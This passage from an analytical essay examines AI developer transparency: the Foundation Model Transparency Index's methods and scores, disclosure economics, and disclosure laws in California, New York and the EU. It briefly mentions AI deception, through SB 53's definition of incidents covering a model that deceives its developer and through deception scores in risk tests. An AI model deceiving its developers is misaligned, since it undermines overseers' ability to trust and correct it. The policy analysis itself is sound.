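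The sceptics therefore give good reasons not to rely on publication alone, but they don't show that it is useless. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's evidence is about customers, not the experts and officials who read risk reports. O'Neill's demand that people be able to check what they are told requires some people to have more evidence, and Ananny and Crawford's concern about power is a reason to get information to people who have power.

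Regulators with power over a company can also fail to hold it to account when the public knows too little. Silicon Valley Bank, a lender to technology companies, collapsed in March 2023 even though government supervisors had been examining it for years. The Federal Reserve's own review found 31 unresolved warnings, about three times the average for similar banks, and concluded that supervisors had not pushed the bank hard enough. The warnings were confidential, so depositors and shareholders could not ask why the bank had left them unresolved.

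## Whether transparency can be defined and measured

Whether Silicon Valley Bank was transparent depends on whose knowledge counts, because its supervisors knew about its unresolved problems and its depositors did not. The term is just as vague when applied to AI developers. Wan and colleagues call transparency "a nebulous concept" and think this vagueness holds back progress. To address this, they created the Index, which scores a company's disclosures out of 100, though a precise score can still measure the wrong thing.

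### What the word leaves open

Suppose an official asks four developers how much electricity they used to train their main models.

| Developer | Response | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A | Gives its meter readings to the energy regulator | The public learns nothing |
| B | Publishes an exact figure for a small model that few people use | The figure is about the wrong model |
| C | Publishes a statement that its energy use was "moderate" | The answer has no useful detail |
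| D | Publishes an exact figure for its main model | The figure is three times too low |

All four could call themselves transparent about energy. A regulator planning a power line would learn the most from A, while a journalist would get nothing from it. D looks best to anyone who cannot check its figure, but relying on that figure would do the most damage. Calling a company transparent therefore means little unless we know what the information is about, who receives it, how detailed it is and whether it is true.

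*Organizational Transparency* (Andrew Schnackenberg and Edward Tomlinson, 2016) reviews how management researchers have used the word "transparency" and defines it as the perceived quality of the information that an organisation intentionally shares. It divides quality into three parts: disclosure (people receive the relevant information in time), clarity (they can understand it) and accuracy (it is correct). Developer C fails on clarity and D on accuracy, while A and B have not disclosed what the public needs.

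The word "perceived" makes this definition awkward for regulating companies. Schnackenberg and Tomlinson were studying trust, which depends on what people believe, so D would count as highly transparent until somebody found the error. A regulator needs the figure to be right, whatever readers think. Greg Michener and Katherine Bersch avoid this problem in *Identifying Transparency* (2013) by requiring information to be both visible (complete and easy to find) and "inferable" (people can draw correct conclusions from it).

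*The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* first defines transparency broadly, as being visible and easily understood, and then narrows it to the information that developers share about their models. The narrower definition is easier to score, but it does not require the information to be true. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert prefers "openness in good faith", a phrase from the post introducing a critique of the Index by Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023), *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*. His definition excludes a company that publishes a great deal in order to hide something, but it would be very hard to score, because two honest people could read the same system card and disagree about the company's motives.

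### Open weights and explanations

Wan and colleagues define openness as public access to at least a model's weights, and transparency as public access to information, though people often use the two words as synonyms. A hospital that downloads the weights can run its own tests without relying on the developer's description, but it cannot learn from the weights where the training data came from, how much electricity the training used or which governments have bought the model. In the 2025 edition, Writer scored 72 while keeping its weights private, and Alibaba scored 26 although it had released its own.

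Open weights let outsiders verify some facts about a model, but few about the company that built it. Anyone can check the model size Alibaba has published by counting the weights, whereas readers must take most of Writer's account of its model on trust.

Computer scientists also use "transparency" to mean explaining why a model produced a particular output, a sense that the 2023 edition explicitly set aside. Often even the developer can't explain why its model misplaced a decimal point in a drug dose, but it can still disclose that its testers found the error. A law that required "transparency" without defining it could therefore demand explanations that developers can't give, or let a company publish research on its model's inner workings instead of facts about its business.

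### How the Index team scores a company

The team spent the first three months of 2025 rewriting its 100 indicators. Each has a name, a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. Outside reviewers and an advisory board commented on the drafts.

In late April the team wrote to 23 companies, which it chose for their importance and for variety in location and type of model. Seven agreed to report on their flagship model as of May. They had four weeks, or up to six on request. The team wrote reports on six others, using only what those companies had published. Some of the companies that refused said that they did not consider themselves AI developers or that their staff were too busy. The average score therefore covers 13 selected companies rather than the whole industry.

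Two team members then independently scored every company on every indicator, giving 1 if the disclosure met the written standard and 0 if it did not. They discussed any differences and agreed on a score. Each company received its provisional scores and had a week to send a first reply, and many followed up with long email exchanges and meetings. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.7 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points, rising from 47 to 66.

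Companies' replies mattered much less in 2023, when the eight companies that contested their scores gained an average of 1.25 points. That year, the team accepted only information that was public by September 15. Since 2024, companies have been able to publish new information in their reports.

The team also discloses its own possible conflicts of interest. The Stanford institutes that host the Index have partnerships with Google and IBM, and IBM received the highest score. Kevin Klyman, one of the team's leading members, took a job at Google in October 2025, when, according to the paper, the scores were already final. Readers who suspect favouritism can use the published reports to judge whether IBM's answers deserve their points.

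### One indicator from 2023 to 2025

In the 2023 and 2024 editions, one indicator was whether a developer had described its model's capabilities. The standard was "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". Wan and colleagues came to think that this rewarded useless answers such as "text generation", which every language model can do.

For 2025 they replaced it with a stricter indicator. A developer now has to list the capabilities it specifically optimised for during post-training, the later stage that turns the model into an assistant. Seven of the 13 companies did so. Others listed their models' strengths without making clear whether they had trained for them.

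Buyers benefit from knowing which capabilities a developer trained for. A clinic that reads only that a model "can summarise medical notes" cannot tell whether the developer worked on this for months or noticed it in a demonstration. If the developer lists medical summaries among the things it trained for, the clinic has more reason to expect the next version to do them well too.

But the new standard misses skills a model picks up by accident. A model might become good at breaking into computers as a side effect of learning to program, and its developer could still earn the point by listing only "programming". The indicators on risk may reveal the omission, but only if the company has thought to test for that skill.

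The change also means that scores from the two years are not directly comparable. Suppose a company's website said in both years, "Our model can write, translate and summarise text." Its score on capabilities would fall from 1 to 0, although the company had not stopped publishing anything.

### What agreement between scorers can show

The two scorers agreed on 1,162 of 1,300 decisions in 2025, or 89.4 per cent, compared with 85.2 per cent in 2023. Some agreement would happen by chance, especially since most of the initial scores were zeros. Before the companies replied, the average was about 31 points out of 100. Two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree 57.2 per cent of the time:

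0.31² + 0.69² = 0.572

Cohen's kappa, a common correction for chance, is the agreement beyond this level as a share of the most that was possible:

(0.894 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572) ≈ 0.75

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The 2023 edition reported a kappa of 0.67, so the scoring seems to have become somewhat more consistent.

The scores can separate companies that are far apart, but they cannot reliably rank companies with similar totals. The scorers disagreed on about 11 indicators per company. Settling each by coin toss would typically have moved a company's total up or down by 1.6 points. That could easily put Amazon, with 39, above Google, with 41, but could not bring OpenAI, with 35, anywhere near AI21 Labs.

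Two scorers can also agree because they are working from the same incomplete information. For the six companies that did not write reports, the team used Claude to build an AI agent that repeated the team's search for information. On average, the agent found relevant material that people had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed material that people had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant documents, so the team had to check everything. The 2023 edition relied on human searches alone, so its scorers may sometimes have agreed on a zero for something a company had published.

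### Whether the score measures transparency

In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach discuss a more basic problem, which is that a measurement can be reliable without having construct validity. It is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and it has construct validity if it captures the intended concept. One of their cases is an American health-care program that used patients' expected costs to measure how much extra care would help them. Cost records can be consistent and still underestimate the needs of people who have trouble getting treatment.

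The Index has a similar weakness, because its scorers can see what a company states but not the evidence behind it. A false figure that meets the written standard earns the same point as a true one. In Schnackenberg and Tomlinson's terms, the Index measures disclosure and to some extent clarity, but not accuracy.

Even an honest answer can be hard to interpret. IBM's 2025 report lists results from seven risk tests, with scores such as 0.87 for deception and 0.81 for leaking personal information (higher is better). The results are labeled Granite 3.0, but the Index scored Granite 3.3. A customer would need to know whether IBM had run the tests again on the newer version.

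The choice to weight all indicators equally also affects the result. A company earns one point for publishing its terms of use and one for publishing how much computing power it used for training, though the second is far harder to find out any other way. Equal weighting also means that topics with more indicators count for more. Data acquisition has 12 and accountability has three, so data acquisition counts four times as much.

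Wan and colleagues break the scores down into 15 topics, which allows a rough check on how much this matters. If each topic counts equally, Amazon passes Google and Meta passes DeepSeek, but the top four companies stay in the same order. The broad ranking therefore does not depend on how many indicators the team wrote on each topic.

The ranking changes more for a reader who cares about one subject. Anthropic beat DeepSeek by 46 points to 32 overall, but on upstream indicators it earned three points and DeepSeek earned at least seven, so someone studying how companies train models would learn more from DeepSeek's disclosures. Anthropic satisfied three of the five risk indicators and DeepSeek satisfied one, so a customer worried about risk would learn more from Anthropic's. For most purposes, the scores by topic are more useful than the total.

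Yes-or-no scoring also does not record partial answers. In 2024, Meta disclosed that it had used 16,000 chips. In 2025, it disclosed the type of chip and a total of 7.38 million chip-hours, but not the number of chips. Wan and colleagues list this change as a regression, but chip-hours are more useful than the number of chips to an outsider estimating training compute by Epoch AI's method.

Some indicators reward conduct rather than disclosure. In 2025, Mistral's entry for open weights clearly described Medium 3 as a closed-weights model, but it earned no point because the indicator covers whether the company has released the weights. There may be good reasons to want companies to release them, but a company that says it keeps them private is being transparent about its decision.

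### The fall from 58 to 40

The best-known result of the 2025 edition is that the average score fell from 58 to 40 (the exact figure, 40.69, rounds to 41). Wan and colleagues conclude in their abstract that progress "has deteriorated". The criteria had also changed, and Stanford University (2025) reported the fall "with this change in criteria in mind". Only nine indicators stayed the same. The team adapted 36 from the old list and wrote 55 new ones.

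The companies also changed, as five of the 14 in the 2024 edition dropped out and four new ones came in. The fairest simple comparison uses the nine that appeared in both. For 2025, the paper's text gives Anthropic both 43 and 46, and Meta both 28 and 31, but only 46 and 31 produce the reported average of 40.69. Stanford CRFM also reports a 29-point fall for Meta, which would take its score from 60 to 31.

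| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | IBM |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Writer |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | AI21 Labs |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Google |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Amazon |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | OpenAI |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Meta |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | Index team |
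| Average | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 | |

The average for these nine companies fell by about six points, roughly a third of the overall drop. The other 11 points come from changes in which companies were included. Those that dropped out had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 in 2025.

It is hard to say how much of the remaining six points comes from the new indicators, because some revisions made points harder to earn and others made them easier. For example, the standard on capabilities became stricter, but the team eased another requirement by covering a company's five largest data sources instead of all of them. A researcher could learn more by rescoring the companies' 2024 reports on the 36 adapted indicators. This would not work for most of the new indicators, since nobody asked the companies about those subjects in 2024.

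Some of the decline is certainly real, however the average is calculated. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI had previously described how its reviewers and automated systems detect misuse, and when it warns, suspends or bans a user. The system card for o3, the model scored in 2025, has little on enforcement beyond a note that the model can refuse to generate an image.

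The average score of the six companies that have appeared in all three editions rose from 36 in 2023 to 54 in 2024, then fell to 43 in 2025, which was still higher than in 2023. But there was no single industry-wide trend. Over the whole period, AI21 Labs gained 41 points and Amazon 27, while Meta lost 23 and OpenAI 13.

### Who writes the report

In 2023 the Index team wrote all the reports from public information. For the 2024 edition, described in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024), the companies wrote all 14 reports. They published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which accounts for much of the rise in the average score from 37 to 58. In 2025 companies wrote only seven of the 13 reports, and the average score fell most of the way back to its 2023 level.

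In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25. One reason is that a company's staff know things outsiders cannot find out, such as how it organises the teams that build a model. Another is that a company unwilling to write a report may be more secretive in general.

Wan and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with six indicators that can be satisfied only with evidence that is already public. These include whether anyone can download the weights and whether the company publishes a log of changes. Companies that wrote reports satisfied 4.6 of the six on average, and the rest satisfied 3.5. The companies with reports were more open, but only by a factor of 1.3, compared with 2.2 for the whole Index. Six indicators are too few for a confident estimate, but much of the gap on the whole Index probably comes from writing a report.

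This also affects the comparison between years. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Without them, the average for the other seven companies scored in both years fell only from 56 to 54. That average is also misleading, because five of the seven lost points and gains by IBM and Writer nearly offset those losses. The median score of the seven fell from 56 to 41.

Report-writing affects the scores but does not make them wrong, since the public gains any new fact IBM puts in its report and has less information when Mistral writes none. But the Index partly measures a company's willingness to take part in it. Mistral might have answered the same questions if a customer or a regulator had asked.

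### Points for information a company does not have

A developer can sometimes earn a point without disclosing the information an indicator covers. In the 2023 edition, a developer generally got credit for stating that it did not do what an indicator covered, such as collecting feedback from users. Since 2025 it can also get credit by stating that it lacks the information and naming whoever has it. For example, a developer that rents its computers may not know how much electricity they used, because only the cloud provider has the readings. If a contract prevents a developer from disclosing something, the developer generally gets the point for saying so clearly.

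These rules are somewhat reasonable. They avoid penalising a small company for records it never had, and once the company names its cloud provider, a regulator knows whom to ask. But a reader who sees a score of 1 cannot tell whether the company published a figure or explained why it had none.

The scores for usage data show how misleading this can be. Writer satisfied all five indicators on the subject and IBM satisfied four, yet Wan and colleagues note that both companies say they lack key information from their business customers about how much people use the models and for what. No company in the Index gave detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model, but someone who saw only Writer's perfect score would probably assume that Writer had. The team could solve this by using a different symbol for answers in which a company says it lacks the information, even if those answers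 still counted toward the total.

### EleutherAI's critique

About a week after the first edition came out, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that builds open models, published the critique that Lambert helped to write. The main objection was that the Index was presented as a measure of the transparency of foundation models but instead measured how well a company had documented a commercial product.

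The critique focuses on BLOOM-Z, a model from BigScience, a large research collaboration that released the weights and the training data. BLOOM-Z scored 53 and GPT-4 scored 48, although OpenAI had published almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. EleutherAI's own scoring gave BLOOM-Z 85. The four writers disclosed that they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions involved in it, so they were hardly neutral, but readers could check many of their examples.

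BLOOM-Z lost a point because its documentation did not name the owner of the computers used in training, but the research paper linked from the documentation did. It lost others for lacking a statement of who could use the model and for what, though EleutherAI thought the model's licence already covered this. EleutherAI judged that more than ten indicators made no sense for a model that anyone can download. For example, BigScience could not know what share of applications belonged to each industry, and tracking users to find out would have invaded their privacy.

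The Index replied in correspondence that a developer would earn the relevant points by stating that it did not store or sell user data. EleutherAI thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance everything they might later be accused of. This objection seems right for a research project with no customers. A company that handles millions of private conversations is different, because silence would not reveal what it does with them, and a regulator can hold it to an explicit denial.

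EleutherAI also calculated that releasing the weights and training data was worth only three points out of 100, though many researchers consider them the foundation of transparency. The index's creators replied that releasing weights helped a developer on six indicators. EleutherAI countered that GPT-4 had earned five of those six without releasing its weights. It also corrected an earlier version of its post, which had overlooked the point for full access to a model.

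Another complaint was that developers could earn points by writing about possible harms. EleutherAI argued that a gun maker does not become more transparent by handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries. The comparison fits general essays on the dangers of AI, but it fits less well when a developer publishes its own test results, which may not be available from anyone else.

The 2025 edition addressed several of these points. The team now describes the Index as a measure of AI companies and leaves out other developers, so a project like BLOOM-Z would no longer qualify. They count a test as reproducible only if the developer has published the code and prompts. They also added indicators for whether developers release training code and describe the data in enough detail for others to recreate it. Wan and colleagues credit conversations with companies for some of the revisions and thank Lambert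 for reviewing the new indicators.

Other complaints still apply. The indicator for releasing the weights is worth only one point. The index still includes an indicator on ways to detect machine-generated content, which EleutherAI had opposed because no reliable method existed for text. EleutherAI also wanted error bars to show the scorers' disagreements, but the team still publishes each total as a single number. The few indicators about weights, data and code are more useful than the total for judging whether researchers can study and reproduce a model.

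### Companies that adapt to the ranking

A ranking can change the behaviour it measures. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), studied how American law schools responded to the annual ranking in *U.S. News & World Report*. Schools shifted money into scholarships for applicants with high test scores, which counted toward their rank. Some moved weaker applicants into part-time programmes whose scores did not count, or gave their unemployed graduates temporary work so they would count as employed. Many administrators thought the ranking was a poor measure of school quality, but felt they had to respond because applicants and employers used it.

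The 2023 edition acknowledges the danger and cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. EleutherAI predicted that the Index would become a "pay-to-win game", in which large companies would hire staff to write something about each indicator, whether or not it was useful. So far the largest companies have not tried very hard to score well. Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta all scored between 31 and 41 in 2025.

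In 2025, for the first time, the team gave companies an example of a satisfactory answer for each indicator. Almost every answer in IBM's report copies the format of the example, and IBM's score rose by 31 points. IBM may have included some of those answers mainly to raise its score, but it also disclosed a breakdown of what its model cost, which outsiders could hardly have estimated.

Copying the format is therefore less worrying than what some law schools did when they hired their own graduates for a few months, which improved the schools' employment rates without doing much for the graduates' careers. If a company publishes a true and useful fact to gain a point, the public still gets the fact. The harm comes when a company earns the point with something false or empty, or neglects subjects that the Index does not cover. Wan and colleagues mention that OpenAI has disclosed much more than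 Anthropic about how its models affect users' mental health after release. No indicator covers this, so OpenAI gets no credit for it, and a manager who only wanted a higher score would assign staff to other work.

Frequent changes to the indicators make them harder to game, but also make it harder to compare one year with another. School examination boards face the same problem, and many repeat some old questions in each new paper so that they can compare students from different years. The nine indicators the Index team kept are too few for this, since each accounts for 11 per cent of their combined score. If the team kept 30 of its current indicators and replaced others as the technology changed, readers could use those 30 to see whether companies were disclosing more.

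## Whether companies will disclose enough without a law

A low score on the Index matters to a company only if it drives away customers, investors or staff. According to one line of economic theory, withholding information always has this effect, because buyers assume the worst about a seller that hides something. If that were true of developers, they would publish nearly everything buyers want to know, and a disclosure law would add little.

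### Why silence should look bad

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) set out the theory. Suppose each seller knows its product's quality and can prove it at no cost. A seller may stay silent but may not lie. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth.

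If sellers' quality were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and all of them stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 0.5. A seller with a quality of 0.9 would earn more by proving it, and so would every other seller above 0.5. Buyers would then realise that the silent sellers were all below 0.5 and pay them only 0.25, so the sellers between 0.25 and 0.5 would disclose too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by disclosing.

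Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) added a cost of disclosing, such as the profit a company loses when rivals read what it publishes. Suppose the cost is 0.2, and let t be the quality at which a seller gains equally from disclosing and staying silent. The silent sellers then range from 0 to t, so buyers pay them t/2. A seller at t that discloses gets t − 0.2. Setting the two equal gives:

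t − 0.2 = t/2, so t = 0.4

Sellers with a quality below 0.4 stay silent, and buyers pay them 0.2. A seller with a quality of 0.3 would keep only 0.1 after paying 0.2 to disclose, which is less than it gets by staying silent. Silence is therefore a bad sign, but it doesn't prove that a product is worthless, since a silent seller's product could be worth anything from 0 to 0.4. If disclosure cost 0.5 or more, even the best seller would stay silent.

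### Where developers differ from the sellers in the theory

The result depends on several assumptions, and relaxing them one at a time increases the silence.

| Situation | Sellers that stay silent |
|---|---|
| Disclosure is free | Almost none |
| Disclosure costs 0.2 | Those below 0.4 |
| It costs 0.2, and half of buyers assume silent sellers are average | Those below 0.6 |
| It costs 0.2, and buyers will pay for only half of a product's quality | Those below 0.8 |
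| Disclosure is free, but half of sellers don't know their own quality | Those that know it and are below about 0.41, and all those that don't |

Buyers often fail to notice what a seller has left out. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin had volunteers play a game in which one player knew a secret number and could reveal it or say nothing. The other player had to guess the number, and the first player earned more if the guess was high. The players who knew the number revealed it when it was high and hid it when it was lower. This worked because many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence, and they needed repeated feedback to learn to be. A hospital choosing a model gets very little feedback, since it may never find out what a silent developer was hiding.

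The assumption about what buyers will pay for fails more often. A bank might pay extra for a model that makes fewer mistakes, but probably not for one whose training used less water. If buyers will pay for only 40 per cent of the quality in the example, no company discloses, however good its product is. This is the same gap between private and social benefit that makes information a public good. Suspicious buyers don't close it, because they are suspicious only about things that affect them.

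Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) explains the last row of the table. If some sellers have no information, buyers can't tell whether a silent seller is hiding a bad result or never ran the test. A developer can choose to be uninformed by skipping a test, such as one for dangerous biological knowledge. It then has no result to disclose, and outsiders may treat it no worse than a developer that ran the test and withheld the result.

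Finally, the theory assumes that sellers can't lie, so even voluntary disclosure depends on some law against false claims. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) says that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company that makes false claims about its safeguards. But the FTC would first have to find out that the claims were false.

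Salad dressing is a good test of the unravelling theory, because fat content is cheap to measure, means much the same for every brand and matters to many buyers. American law made nutrition labels compulsory on most packaged food in 1994. Alan Mathios's *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000) compares supermarket sales before and after. When labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one and most high-fat dressings did not. After they became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost a significant share of the market, which suggests that shoppers had not already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles. If voluntary disclosure was incomplete for salad dressing, it is unlikely to be more complete for foundation models, which are much harder to compare.

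### What developers disclosed in 2025

The 2025 Index is a useful test of voluntary disclosure because Wan and colleagues finished collecting information before the main American laws on AI disclosure took effect. In their results, companies published most about subjects that customers ask about or where disclosure protects the company in court, and least about what went into the model and what happened after release.

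| Topic | Average share of points earned |
|---|---|
| Protections for customers who build on the model | 75% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |
| Release, including versions and terms of use | 69% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Impact | 29% |
| Computing power, energy and water | 26% |
| Usage data | 25% |
| Properties of the training data | 15% |

This pattern fits the theory once the failed assumptions are considered. All 13 companies published their terms of use, which set out who is liable if something goes wrong. Twelve published capability tests, which help sell the model, but only four published risk tests at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may fear lawsuits if they report risks. The low scores for data and computing power have two possible causes, though. Few customers pay for these facts, and publishing them could help rivals or plaintiffs.

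Scores for individual companies ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. The large American developers scored between 31 (Meta) and 46 (Anthropic). Midjourney and Mistral earned no upstream points.

Wan and colleagues also compare several types of company. IBM scores so far above the others that including it can change a comparison a great deal.

| Comparison | Gap in average score | Gap without IBM |
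|---|---|---|
| Mainly business customers (4) against the rest (9) | 39 | 30 |
| Wrote its own report (7) against the rest (6) | 29 | 22 |
| Open weights (5) against closed (8) | 15 | 4 |
| Signed at least part of the EU's Code of Practice (8) against the rest (5) | 11 | 4 |
| Based in the United States (9) against elsewhere (4) | 8 | 1 |

The differences in scores by country, by whether companies release their model weights, and by whether they signed the EU's Code of Practice nearly vanish when one company is excluded. The code, a guide to complying with the EU's AI law, also came out partway through the scoring, so it can hardly have caused the difference between signatories and other companies.

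### Whether the scores reflect choice or cost

Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how highly each company prioritises transparency. Their main evidence is how widely the scores vary. In each large group of upstream indicators, at least one company earned no points while another earned 90 per cent or more, so current conditions neither force nor prevent disclosure. They think business customers give developers a reason to be open, since a firm that builds on a model takes on some of its risks. IBM's advertising, for example, contrasts its Granite models with others trained on pirated data. The largest developers seem to want to avoid a very low rank but to gain little from a high one.

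The evidence on business customers is weaker than it looks, because anyone who sorts 13 companies in half a dozen ways is fairly likely to find some striking pattern. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) all wrote their own reports, which raises scores. Compared only with the three others that wrote reports (Google, OpenAI and Meta), they still lead by 32 points. If business focus made no difference, the chance that the top three would all come from these four companies is (4/13) × (3/12) × (2/11), or about 1.4 per cent, but that figure doesn't account for the other ways of sorting the companies.

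Refusals make the comparison even less reliable. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the team contacted wrote reports, but in 2025 only seven of 23 did. Microsoft, which took part in 2024, declined in 2025, as did Apple, Nvidia and Cohere. Cohere sells mainly to businesses. One company told the team that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for firms with business customers, which is nearly the opposite of the explanation Wan and colleagues favour. The team itself wrote reports for only six of the companies that did not, choosing those it considered especially important, so a reluctant business supplier could drop out of the Index. Adding two such suppliers with scores of 25, the average for companies that did not write reports, would lower the business group's average from 68 to 54.

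Another explanation is that IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs have less to lose from openness than companies racing to build the most capable model. Amazon, which also sells mainly to businesses but competes with Google and OpenAI in building large models, scored 39, close to Google's 41. This suggests that a company's competitive position matters at least as much as who its customers are. But Meta published much more about Llama 3.1 than about Llama 4, so companies facing similar competition can still disclose different amounts.

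"Choice" and "cost" overlap as explanations, since managers choose partly by weighing costs, but the distinction affects how much public pressure can achieve. Campaigners and rankings might persuade other companies to follow IBM if its openness came from values that any board could adopt. If IBM was open because it had little to lose, OpenAI and Google would need a law or much more demanding customers to do the same. Thirteen companies are too few to separate the two explanations. However, OpenAI's score fell 14 points between 2024 and 2025 while its number of users kept growing, so openness does not seem to have mattered much to its customers.

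### How companies kept their promises

Companies can also promise governments that they will disclose. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Wan and colleagues cite research that looked for evidence that the companies had kept these commitments. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 had published nothing about protecting model weights from theft. The Index then included a question on the same subject, and eight of its 13 companies published an answer, some of them for the first time. Companies seem to have disclosed more in response to a specific question with a public score than after making a general promise.

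Companies can also disclose late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 but published its model card about three weeks later, so early customers could not read about the risks before using the model. Google explained that the first version had been experimental.

More recently, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include several of the largest developers, reviewed more than 150 documents to see how well 13 organisations reported on the effects of their models. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) found that the public can now learn more than before about how people use AI and what that might mean for jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. The leading companies had made moderate progress on reporting incidents and policy violations, and the rest had made only limited progress. American law requires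 companies to report child sexual abuse material when they find it, and they do. The law seldom requires them to report other kinds of misuse, and nobody outside the companies knows the scale of most of these.

### What California requires

The United States has no federal law specifically for developers of highly capable AI, and no general duty to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused harm, as Merken and Scarcella explain. But a company with listed shares must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state requires companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain personal data. Australia's Medicare breach would probably have fallen outside both rules, because OpenAI had no listed shares and found no evidence that its agent had read patients' records.

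California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" AI models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It puts most of its duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Smaller developers of frontier models must publish only basic facts, such as a model's intended uses.

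Other information goes to the state, not the public. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The public will get an anonymized annual summary of the incident reports, starting in 2027.

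SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which partly secures the truthfulness that Grossman and Milgrom assumed. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is a small sum for the largest companies: Anthropic took in about as much every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. An official finding that a company lied about its safety tests could cost it far more in lost contracts.

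One of the law's two large gaps is its definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires death or injury, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Most of the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 hurt nobody, so the companies could argue that they had no duty to report them. The law would apply more clearly to a breach that killed someone, but the warning would then come late.

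The other gap is the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 did not exceed that number. California counts later training as well as the original run, and may count work on an earlier model that a developer builds on, so Anthropic's count might not match the legal one. If the counts do match, the company could release most of its models without the risk summaries that SB 53 requires for new frontier models. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review each year whether the law's definitions are out of date.

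### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. The act gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. AI Law Tracker, a commercial database of AI legislation, lists its effective date as January 1, 2027. SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on putting such laws into practice.

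The EU's AI Act covers more companies. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models, the law's term for something close to foundation models, have applied since August 2, 2025. The European Commission gained the power to fine those developers a year later. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's annual revenue were twice what it earned in the first half of 2026, its maximum fine would be almost $1 billion.

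| Law | Who must comply | What the public sees | What only officials see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on those earning over $500 million | Safety framework, and risk summaries for new models | Individual incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, from January 2027 | Safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours |
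| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU, with extra duties for the most powerful | Summary of training data | Technical documentation on request, and serious incidents involving the most powerful models |

Developers in Europe must also give technical information to businesses that build on their models, which can often use it better than the public can. Further duties generally apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

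Companies can meet most of these duties by following the Code of Practice. Under the Code, the developer of one of the most powerful models must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks before releasing it in Europe. A first report of a serious incident is due within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days if there is a serious cybersecurity breach, and up to 15 days for other harms. Seven of the companies in the 2025 Index had signed the whole Code by December 2025, and xAI had signed part of it. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and AI21 Labs had not signed, but they must still obey the law.

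The training-data summary is the Act's main disclosure to the public, and every developer must publish one, whether or not it signed the Code. Wan and colleagues expect the summaries to raise scores in later editions of the Index, because they matched their data indicators to the Commission's template. The increase may take a while, because developers have until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the European market before August 2025, which probably includes most of the models in the 2025 Index.

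### Early signs of compliance

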